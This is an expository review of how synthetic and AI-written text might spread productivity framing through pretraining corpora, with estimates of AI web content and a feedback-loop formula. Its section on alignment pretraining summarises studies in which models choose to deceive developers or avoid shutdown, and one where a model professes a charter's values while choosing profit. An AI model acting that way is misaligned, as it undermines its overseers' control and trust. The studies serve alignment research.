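Reward training can only favour answers that a model can already give, and that range depends largely on pretraining. Developers now use other models to write or rewrite much of the pretraining text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report that several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Arcee's Trinity Large, were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for the open corpus Nemotron-CC, equal to about a third of Olmo 3's entire pretraining corpus.

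*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the later part of OLMo 2's pretraining included about 10.6 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics. As with Olmo 3, such totals are weak evidence about productivity framing, since much of the text is technical. Rewritten web pages are more likely to spread the framing, because a model rewriting the web also rewrites what people say about illness, friendship and retirement.

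### Writing a document from a topic and a format

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released the best-known early example, Cosmopedia, in 2024. *More Data or Better Data?* (2025) describes it as 25 billion tokens of educational text in more than 30 million files, written by the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

Developers who make such a corpus usually go through four steps:

1. They choose a topic. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the researchers drew keywords at random from Common Crawl.
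2. They put the topic into a template that sets a format, such as a textbook chapter, and often a type of reader.
3. A model writes the document.
4. A filter removes near-duplicates and sometimes weak documents.

Random keywords should produce roughly the same mix of subjects as the web, while a list of school subjects would leave out most of private life. Hugging Face said it wanted Cosmopedia to cover many topics with few duplicates, so it varied the source material, format and intended audience.

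The format probably matters more than the topic. A textbook chapter on friendship can describe how friendships form and end, but a how-to guide has to start from something the reader wants to achieve, such as making friends. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025), which modelled part of its data on the second version of Cosmopedia, asked for textbook units, stories and "how-to" guides. It generated 20 million documents and kept 15 million after removing near-duplicates with a filter that, like the one in *Self-Instruct*, compared wording rather than frames.

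A template can also suggest a frame through the style it specifies. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and its Impact* (2024) includes a template for a textbook unit in "a narrative style akin to Michael Lewis". Lewis is known for books about finance and sport, such as *The Big Short* and *Moneyball*, in which people get ahead by noticing what others have missed. That style could suit a chapter on bond markets, but it might lead a model to write a chapter on old age around a hero who beats the odds.

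The generating model gets only a keyword and a template, so it supplies nearly all of the content. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, lists the "idiosyncrasies" of large generating models among the method's limits. If the generator tends to treat a good life as a productive one, nothing in the procedure corrects that tendency.

However, Cosmopedia has not done well in recent comparisons. Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on eight existing corpora and tested them on twelve benchmarks. The model trained on Cosmopedia averaged 10.33, compared with 13.77 for the one trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages. Results like these give developers a reason to rewrite existing pages instead, which leaves the generator less freedom.

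### Rewriting pages from the web

Niklaus and colleagues compared twelve prompts for rewriting web text. For most of their tests, Google's Gemma 3 1B rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens. The researchers mixed the result in equal parts with original pages and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on the mixture. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reading, reasoning, everyday language, mathematics and tables, but not values or advice about life.

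Four formats that the researchers designed (mathematical problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials) beat DCLM, but a plain paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia did not. The researchers used the four formats to build FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 hours of GPU time, while Cosmopedia took more than 10,000 hours for a twentieth of the text.

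A source page's framing is the first influence on the synthetic text made from it, and quality filters affect which pages are available. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two common filters. FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational pages are. DCLM's classifier was trained on instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A diary entry about a parent's illness would probably score low on both, while a page called "What caring for my mother taught me about time management" might do better.

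Rewriting can make low-rated pages useful for pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model only on pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, and its average score was 11.82. When they replaced half of those pages with tutorials made from the lowest-rated ones, the average rose to 12.99. Developers therefore have a reason to rewrite pages they would once have discarded, so some personal writing might reach a model mainly as instructions.

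The prompt can also affect what the model keeps from a page. One of Nvidia's prompts for Nemotron-CC, "Extract Knowledge", directs the model towards a list of disciplines that includes business and management, and instructs it to ignore anything without "useful facts or knowledge". A model that followed this closely could keep a page's advice on applying for carer's leave and drop the writer's reasons for taking it. In the comparison, this prompt scored lowest of the twelve, so developers who follow the benchmarks may stop using it.

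The generating model matters less here than in Cosmopedia's method, since the page supplies the facts, but it still has some influence. For most prompts, using a model with more than about a billion parameters brought little or no benefit. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 gave better results than five other small models, even though only 57% of the equations in its mathematical problems were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen3. SmolLM2's texts were much more varied, with 1,897 different openings in 10,000 samples against Qwen3's 40. Niklaus and colleagues think this variety explains the better scores. If they are right, developers have a practical reason to avoid the most repetitive generators, which might limit the spread of a single frame.

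### A year of care, rewritten

The following page and its rewriting are invented, to illustrate what a format can do.

> In March I stopped working to look after my father. It was a good year. Most days very little happened. He sat by the window and got the names of the birds wrong, and after a while I stopped correcting him. I couldn't tell you what I learned. I had meant to finish my accounting course and never opened a book.

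The tutorial prompt that Niklaus and colleagues used asks for a step-by-step guide that will "preserve all essential information". A generator might produce this:

> **How to care for an ageing parent at home**
> 1. Arrange time away from work before you begin.
> 2. Set up a comfortable seat with a view.
> 3. Share a simple activity, such as birdwatching.
> 4. Avoid correcting small mistakes.
> 5. Postpone other commitments, such as courses.

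The tutorial keeps the job, the window, the birds and the course, but leaves out the statement that the year was good. It therefore no longer suggests that a year can be good when nothing gets finished. It also presents the neglected course as sensible planning. No step is false or unkind, and a reader with an ageing parent might find the list more useful than the original.

The list turns the year into a task that someone can do well or badly, but this is not yet productivity framing because the list does not mention output or achievement. A title such as "How to make the most of a career break" would make it productivity framing. The prompt does not specify what is essential, so a more careful generator could also add a line saying that the time together was worth having.

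The page would come out differently in other formats. The scores below are the averages Niklaus and colleagues found for each format, but the descriptions are guesses.

| Format | Average score | What the page might become |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation in the same style | 13.73 | Another paragraph about the father and the birds |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | The five steps above |
| FAQ | 14.45 | "Was it a good year?" "Yes, although the author did not finish the course." |
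| Table | 14.83 | Columns for activity and result, with little to put under "result" |
| Mathematical problem | 15.31 | A sum about ten months of lost pay, with an invented salary |

The continuation would keep most of the author's attitude, and it has the lowest score in the table. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks test facts, reading and arithmetic. A developer who chose formats by these scores could end up with fewer pages like the original without intending to favour one view of life.

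The mixture still includes original pages. In a separate test, Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% and got the best results between 60% and 80%. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of original passages about what makes a good year had productivity framing and 60% of rewritten ones did, the overall share would be 45% if half the passages were synthetic and 54% if 80% were.

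The effect on an assistant could be larger than expected from these averages. A chatbot's answer looks more like a tutorial or an FAQ than a diary, so the model might rely mostly on what it learned from the rewritten pages when it gives advice. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Experiments that changed the documents

Studies have shown that pretraining documents can change how a model behaves, though most of these studies used text about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some of the models also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding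 shutdown.

Without the extra documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Many of the documents described situations like those in the test, but the documents about well-behaved AI also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on those questions.

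One possible reason for the difference is that the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more had little effect. Similarly, if human writing is already full of productivity advice, another billion tokens of it might hardly change a model, while the same amount of text with a different view of a good life might change it a lot. Filtering may also be less effective than adding such text. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the corpus, the rate fell only to 31%.

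Much of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues trained their models further with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, using data based on Olmo 3's. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the one without them. The model that had learned from documents about bad behaviour also ended up better aligned than the one with no extra documents. Later training can evidently reverse the direction of an influence, so the finished assistant may not adopt the framing of its pretraining documents.

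These were small models that answered multiple-choice questions, with one training run for each condition and no reasoning training. OpenAI followed up the experiment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's study the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

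The experiment by Baines and colleagues comes closest to testing a view of success, because one of its two motives is profit. They midtrained two models, meaning they trained them further on documents after the main part of pretraining. One model's documents described dispatchers who assign ships' crews by a fair-minded charter, and the other's described dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

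*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values, depending on the documents a model learned from beforehand. But in the dispatch experiment, when Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favour profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those examples contained tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 190 million in midtraining. A small amount of copied instruction data could similarly outweigh much more synthetic pretraining text, at least if the two directly conflicted.

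The model still described the charter's rules, however, and claimed to prefer them to profit, about as often as before. This is worrying in an agent that assigns crews. When an assistant gives advice, what it says is the behaviour that matters, so a frame from pretraining might last longer in advice than the 13% figure suggests.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested a value unrelated to AI safety. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents that favoured compassion for animals or a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the models trained on documents scored 76.8% and those trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents had lost their advantage, though this does not show that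 they had no effect left. The documents also contained about 27 times as many tokens, so the first comparison does not show that the document format itself works better.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also had three models write documents from the same templates. The model trained on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 text and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast text. These results suggest that the generating model matters, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers, and AI judges can favour models trained on text the judges wrote. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

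### Work and efficiency in the background

No published study appears to have varied pretraining text about success and then measured the effect on a model's advice. A small study of this kind would be fairly cheap to run, because Niklaus and colleagues have released their rewritten data. Researchers could train one small model on pages rewritten as tutorials and another on continuations of the same pages, then have both complete a sentence such as "Looking back, it was a good year because".

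Two of the corpora in this line of research contain ideas about work that the researchers were not studying. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted models to associate compassion with good outcomes, so their documents justified concern for animals by its results, presenting it as a source of "increased efficiency, innovation, sustainability". They measured whether their models became more compassionate and found that the effect extended to humans, but they did not measure whether the models also became more inclined to justify things by their efficiency.

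*Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares a corpus based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude with a value-neutral one. The researchers had a Claude model write a handbook on careful work, with sections such as "Balancing thoroughness with economy", and generated the neutral corpus from it. The handbook avoids ethics, honesty and personal relationships, so it is a reasonable control for a study of those subjects, but a study of productivity framing would test its effects instead of using it as a control.

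## AI-written web pages and self-help books

AI-written web pages can enter a training corpus without anyone choosing to include them, unlike synthetic pretraining text, which developers order. For example, a roofer might ask a chatbot for a page about gutters, a blogger might ask for ten habits of successful people, and a crawler might collect both. Such pages could spread productivity framing if there are enough of them, if they pass the filters that developers apply to web text, and if they use the framing more than human-written pages do. Researchers have measured the number of AI-written pages fairly well, but they have only partly measured how filters affect them and have hardly studied how often they use productivity framing.

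### How many pages models have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which leaves out login screens and most short posts. In August 2026, about 24% of these pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

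A detector's raw output would give a different figure, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. Suppose that a share *p* of all pages contain AI text, and that a detector flags a share *s* of those pages and a share *f* of the human ones. The share of all pages it flags is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

and the true share is therefore

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Visokay and colleagues applied the same idea with a more elaborate model, which used two detectors and different error rates for different kinds of page. They found *f* by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They found *s* by using collections of known AI text, and the detector caught about 72.5% of the fully AI-written English text.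 With these error rates, a detector that flagged 25% of English-only pages would imply a true share of about 30%.

AI text has spread unevenly. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least connected groups hold 71% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since late 2021. The share was also higher for English-only pages (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%), and higher on .com addresses (29.5%) than on .gov ones (5.8%).

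Other estimates range from 10% to 50%. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest, finding significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, for English-only pages, is 32.8%, more than three times as high. The gap is surprising because both teams took their pages from Common Crawl and used Open Pangram.

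Pew reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for detector errors, but the correction closes only a little of the gap. Pew's version of the test flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If *f* is 1% and *s* is 72.5%, a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 13%. The same detector produced far more false alarms for Visokay and colleagues, which suggests that Pew set a stricter cut-off. A stricter cut-off would also miss more AI text, particularly pages that a person wrote and a model then edited. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about how much help from a model makes a page "AI-written".

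The share of AI-written pages also depends on their age. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages published since ChatGPT's release, over a third showed signs of AI authorship. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from a different archive, the Internet Archive, and found that about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

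The highest estimate is in Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and found that about half of those published in early 2026 were written mainly by AI. It included only pages with a publication date and a label in their code that marks them as articles, so a marketing blog post would qualify but a roofer's home page usually would not. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that many people use AI to outline, draft or edit, so the line between AI and human articles is less clear than it appears in Graphite's chart.

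*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites instead of pages. It judges each site on 15 pages and classes it as AI-dominated if nearly all of its prose seems to come from a model. This method wrongly flags only about one in 800 human-written sites, but it does not count sites that use AI only some of the time.

| Source | What the share covers | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
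| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT, uncorrected | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly AI text | January–July 2026 | 21% |

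He and Govindan regard their figure as a lower bound because the cheap detector they used misses output from the newest models. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, they made 67 sites with the new version, and their method recognised none of them.

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages is rising faster than before. Both can be true, because a steady flow of new pages, half of them AI-written, keeps raising the AI share of a web made up mostly of older pages. But that flow alone would make the rise slow down, so something else must be adding AI text, such as pages that aren't articles, or owners who publish faster once they use a model. A study by He and Govindan found some support for faster publishing. Among older sites in search results,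 those that had become AI-dominated had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times for other sites.

### What the pages are like

None of these counts measures whether a page treats life as a project. The closest evidence is about tone and variety. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text on monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. They found support for two of them, that the web became more positive in tone and its pages more alike in meaning as AI text became more common. They found no significant decline in factual accuracy or variety of style.

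The average score for positive sentiment was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the others. The team measured similarity in meaning with the same cosine measure as the earlier comparison of chatbot and human advice. Pairs of AI pages scored 0.070 on average, and pairs of other pages scored 0.053. The AI figure is about a third higher, but both are close to zero, so two random AI pages still have very little in common. A narrowing of views on one subject, such as what makes a good year, would be hard to see in an average over every subject on the web.

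The monthly correlations are weak evidence of cause, because the AI share rose throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose. Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids this problem, but the two groups come from different kinds of publisher, and a company's page is likely to be cheerful whether a person or an AI writes it. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of AI-dominated sites and 59.9% of other sites, and personal sites were rarely AI-dominated.

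A cheerful page also needn't have productivity framing. The invented page about a year spent caring for a father describes the year as good, so a sentiment classifier might well label it positive. A stern page about wasted mornings could have productivity framing and still score as negative.

Who publishes AI-written pages might matter more than their tone. If businesses publish most of the new AI pages and individuals still write their own, the growth of AI text makes personal writing a smaller part of the web. Personal writing is a likely place to find accounts of a good life that don't involve getting things done. Such accounts would then make up a smaller share of a model's training data, even if no AI page favoured achievement. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have counted them.

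How-to guides are closer to the subject. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a site of practical instructions. For 43.8% of these searches, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI-dominated site. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others. Graphite says that AI articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, but a crawler can collect a page whether or not a search engine shows it.

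A few people can be responsible for a lot of this text. For example, He and Govindan found 18 AI-dominated sites that share one advertising account and cover subjects such as recipes, home and lifestyle. The sites have more than 290,000 posts in total, and each site credits all of its articles to a single invented author. If the owner's instructions to the model asked for "actionable tips", that could affect the framing of every post. The framing would then come at least as much from the owner's idea of what attracts clicks as from any habit of the model.

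Sites that switched to AI would allow a much better test than comparing AI pages with human ones. In a study by He and Govindan, 34,172 sites had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and on 14% of them the later pages were markedly more AI-like. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic. Researchers could take posts on one subject, such as parental leave, and record the main frame of each post from before and after the change. If productivity framing increased more on these sites than on similar sites that did not switch, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model added it.

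### From the crawl to the training corpus

After a crawler saves a page such as "Ten habits for a successful year" from a small lifestyle site, software extracts the main text and removes menus and footers. The developer then filters the text with rules about language, length and quality, removes duplicates, often scores what is left with a trained classifier, and decides how much of each kind of text to use.

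He and Govindan's method includes several of these steps, because they wanted pages with enough ordinary prose for a detector to judge. They borrowed their quality rules from Dolma, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Starting from about 50 million pages in their recent Common Crawl sample, they kept the following shares:

| After this step | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|
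| The page has English text | 92.1% |
| It has at least 200 tokens | 32.0% |
| It passes Dolma's quality rules | 27.1% |
| No more than half of it repeats other pages on the site | 20.7% |

The minimum length removes far more pages than the quality rules, which passed about 85% of the pages that were long enough. The rules remove lines without closing punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many lines that begin with a bullet point. The page about habits might fail if it is a bare list. A chatbot would usually write a smooth paragraph under each habit, though, and that version should pass easily because the rules catch broken text, which chatbots seldom produce.

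He and Govindan classified sites only on pages that had passed these rules, so their results show that a lot of AI text gets through. But the shares in the table combine AI and human pages, so they can't be used to tell which kind passes more often. The method also doesn't cover the later steps, the trained classifier and the final choice of proportions, where a developer's preferences have more influence.

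Those later steps could change the AI share a lot. If *a* is the share of pages that are AI-written, and the average AI page ends up in the corpus *w* times as often as the average human page, the AI share of the corpus is

$$a' = \frac{aw}{aw + 1 - a}$$

The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that *a* is about 16% for English-only pages in the newest snapshot of a corpus that ends in late 2024, like the Common Crawl part of Olmo 3. The table shows how different values of *w* would change that figure.

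| AI pages relative to human pages (*w*) | AI share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 9% |
| Equally often | 16% |
| Three times as often | 36% |

A corpus that also includes snapshots from earlier years would start with a lower share of AI text, because older snapshots contain less of it. A quality classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations, like Olmo 3's, could raise *w* above 1, though one that scores textbooks above lifestyle sites might lower it below 1. The Allen Institute publishes its data, so researchers could estimate *w* by running a detector on the pages before and after the classifier filters them.

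Even an exact figure for the share of all web pages written by AI might not hold for pages about success, work and how to live. The share among those pages would be the useful figure, since AI-written pages on unrelated topics, such as gutters, may do little to change a model's answers to questions about life.

### The "Success" shelf

Self-help books cover these subjects. Fraiman (2025), in *77% of all “Success” Self-Help Books on Amazon are Likely AI*, examined 844 books published between August 31 and November 28, 2025 in the "Success" part of Amazon's self-help section. He wrote the study for Originality.ai, whose detector classified the sample pages of 651 books (77%) as likely AI-written and those of 180 as likely human-written. The other 13 books had no clear result.

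The titles of likely AI books more often included words such as "Blueprint", "Wealth", "Habits", "Strategies" and "Mindset", while those of likely human books more often included "Purpose", "Journey", "Life" and "Love". This could be the missing evidence that AI authors favour productivity framing and human authors do not.

Originality.ai sells AI detection, so it benefits from alarming results, but the claim that most of these books are AI-written would hold even if its detector were poor. If the detector wrongly flagged one human sample in five and missed no AI text, the true share would still be about 71% by the correction formula above. Fraiman also left out books with an average rating below four stars. If AI books tend to get lower ratings, the AI share would be smaller in his sample than in the whole category.

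Detection errors are a bigger problem for the comparison of titles. Detectors tend to flag predictable text. He and Govindan's method, for example, flagged a site that hosts the Bible because language models can predict the Bible's text so well. A formulaic human-written book with a title like "The Wealth Blueprint" might be more likely to be classed as AI-written than an odd, personal one. The detector would then have created part of the difference between the groups.

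A title is also a poor guide to a book's frame. The seller may choose it to match what people search for, whoever wrote the text. An invented title such as "The Purpose Blueprint" would count for both sides. A title can also mention love when the book is about technique. One prolific author in the study, who likely used AI, has a relationship book with "Emotional Tactics to Keep Your Husband Curious, Loving, and Engaged" in its title. The book is about marriage, but the title presents affection as something to secure with the right methods.

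The sales descriptions are longer than the titles, and in these the contrast is weaker:

| Phrase in the description | Likely AI (666) | Likely human (91) |
|---|---|---|
| "Step into" | 10% | 1% |
| "Love" | 16% | 21% |
| "Your life" | 22% | 29% |

With only 91 human descriptions, the differences for "love" and "your life" are small enough to be chance. The difference for "step into" is too large for that, but Fraiman picked it out as the largest in the data, and the phrase doesn't describe an achievement. He also reports that a group of stock expressions, including "practical", "mindset" and "blueprint", was on average twice as common in AI descriptions. This is better evidence of a focus on methods and plans, though a description is meant to sell the book and may not reflect its emphasis.

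Human authors developed this genre and its view of success long before language models existed. The human-written books in the sample include *The Science of Getting Rich*, which Wallace Wattles published in 1910. A new edition has more than 10,000 reviews on Amazon. A model that learned from such books and then wrote about wealth and habits would be reproducing a human framing. Sampling from the "Success" category also affects the results, because everyone who publishes there has already chosen to write about success.

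Human-written books from 2025 may also be an unusual comparison group, because many authors had switched to AI by then and those who had not may differ from them. Books from the same category in 2019 would make a better baseline. Researchers could have a model write a new book for each 2019 title and subject, then compare how the chapters are framed. If the model's chapters focused on goals and output more often than the originals did, that would be amplification, which researchers cannot distinguish from imitation using the existing data.

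### Many books, fewer readers

"Success" books may not be exceptional. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found AI text in more than half of new Amazon books in general from 2025. The blog Conversable Economist, which summarises an earlier version of their paper, gives the share in a random sample of over 50,000 titles as roughly zero until 2022, 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and above 60% during 2025. The 77% for "Success" books is higher, but it comes from a different detector and from the end of 2025. Monthly e-book releases also rose, from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

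These books attract fewer readers than their share of titles would suggest. In Fraiman's sample, likely AI books averaged 26 reviews and likely human ones 129. Reprinted classics explain much of that gap, but without the 13 most-reviewed titles the averages were still 7 and 17. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that people use AI books less, mostly because authors with low past sales were much more likely to write with AI.

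*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports sales figures for 14,419 self-published novels, though these provide little evidence about self-help books. According to Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of the copies sold. Some still sold well, including one that sold over 80,000 copies in a year.

An AI-written book with seven reviews will hardly spread a frame by influencing people who then write web pages in the same spirit. But if a developer trains on the text directly, an unread book counts as much as a popular one of the same length.

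Crawled web data may contain few of the books, though. Common Crawl covers only pages a crawler can reach, which would usually exclude the text of an e-book. It could more easily pick up the sales description on a shop's page, and Originality.ai's detector flagged 79% of the descriptions in the "Success" category as likely AI-written. A model might therefore learn more from how sellers advertise self-help books than from the advice in them. Developers can also buy or copy collections of books, but the Amazon studies provide no evidence about how many recent self-help titles these collections contain.

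### People who write with a chatbot

Many AI-written pages begin with a person's own draft or opinion, so it matters whether the model preserves that opinion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

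The models made larger changes than the students did and moved the essays' meaning in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. The students' small changes took their essays in different directions. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A Claude model's grammar edit added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned the student's doubt into a problem of implementation, with efficiency as part of the solution. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate how edits change meaning, so it doesn't show how often models add talk of efficiency.

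They also found that AI writing can change which considerations count, which is closer to a change of frame. They compared one human and one AI-written review of each of about 9,000 research papers for a machine learning conference. The AI reviews were 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would scale and 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce it. The human reviews paid more attention to clarity and relevance. Both groups reviewed the same papers, so subject matter cannot explain the difference. However, standards for research are very different from standards for a good life, and caring about reproducibility is not productivity framing.

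In the experiment closest to this subject, 100 Americans wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 45 of them to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily and 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who chose not to use it at all.

The share of essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays had been neutral without AI, about 51 in 100 would have been neutral with heavy use. If AI simply pushed people towards wealth and achievement, the heavy users' essays should instead have argued more often that money does lead to happiness. Their neutrality resembles the tendency not to take sides that other models picked up from WildChat.

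Access to the chatbot was assigned randomly, but participants chose how much to use it, which weakens the evidence that heavy use made their essays more neutral. People without a strong opinion about money may have been happier to let a model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although it would dilute any effect of heavy use. GPT-4o labelled the essays, so the result also depends on which essays it classifies as neutral.

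A neutral essay can have productivity framing too. It might argue that money brings happiness only to people who manage it well and set clear financial goals. Another neutral essay might say that money matters until the rent is paid, and that friends matter after that. Both would be labelled neutral because the labels record only an essay's answer to the question. The experiment is therefore evidence against the chatbot simply pushing essays to conclude in favour of achievement, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what the essays treated as important.

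Essays by heavy chatbot users contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone more often drew on their own experience. Heavy users also said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. Someone who had been happy while broke could have written about that in an essay on money, but with a chatbot writing most of it, they would have been more likely to hand in a paragraph about research on income and well-being.

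## What repeated rounds of training do to a frame

An essay written with a chatbot may end up online, where a crawler can collect it to train the next chatbot. If models use productivity framing more often than people do, each new model could learn from a web that contains a little more of it and then add more. Whether the framing keeps becoming more common depends on how much human writing remains in the training text and whether each model adds its own slant.

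### A formula for the loop

A simple model of the loop needs four quantities:

- *h* is the share of human-written life advice that has productivity framing.
- *a* is the share of the training text on this subject that models wrote.
- *t* is the share of all the training text on this subject that has the frame.
- *b* is how much more often a model uses the frame than its training text does.

A model uses the frame in a share *t* + *b* of its answers. Suppose these answers supply the AI-written part of the next model's training text, while people keep writing as they did before. The framed share of the next model's training text is then

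$$t_{\text{next}} = (1-a)h + a(t+b)$$

The loop settles when a new round no longer changes the share. Setting *t*<sub>next</sub> equal to *t* and solving gives

$$t = h + \frac{ab}{1-a}$$

The models' answers contain the frame more often than this by *b*, so they settle at *h* + *b*/(1 − *a*).

In an invented example, 30% of human advice uses the frame, models write 25% of the training text, and each model uses the frame 20 percentage points more often than its training text does. A model trained only on human writing would use the frame in 50% of its answers. Once AI text is added, the next three models use it in 55%, 56.3% and 56.6% of answers, and later ones approach 56.7%. Most of the increase comes in the first round because only a quarter of each change reaches the next model's training text.

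If *b* is zero, use of the frame instead falls back towards the human level. Suppose an early assistant used the frame in 60% of its answers, and later models only reproduce the mixture they learn from. Successive models then use it in 37.5%, 31.9% and 30.5% of answers, which is soon hard to tell from the human 30%. The frame stays above the human level only if something pushes each new model towards it again.

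Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived the same multiplier shortly before ChatGPT's release. They considered a dataset that gains *m* human examples and *k* model-made ones in each round. If training never shifts a model's bias by more than δ from that of its data, they proved, the total shift from the human data is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Since *a* is *k*/(*m* + *k*), this equals δ/(1 − *a*).

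### What renews the push

The way a model chooses its output can make a common label even more common. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures that don't show whether the women in them are nurses or doctors. People label two thirds of the pictures "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will call every woman a nurse, while one that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability will keep the share at two thirds.

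They saw a large push in an experiment with pictures of activities such as cooking. In the activities they tracked, about 70% of the human labels described the person as female, but the first model did so 90% of the time, a push of 20 points, as in the invented example. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied four fifths. The formula would give impossible values of 110% and 170%, so a constant *b* cannot describe a trait that is already close to its ceiling.

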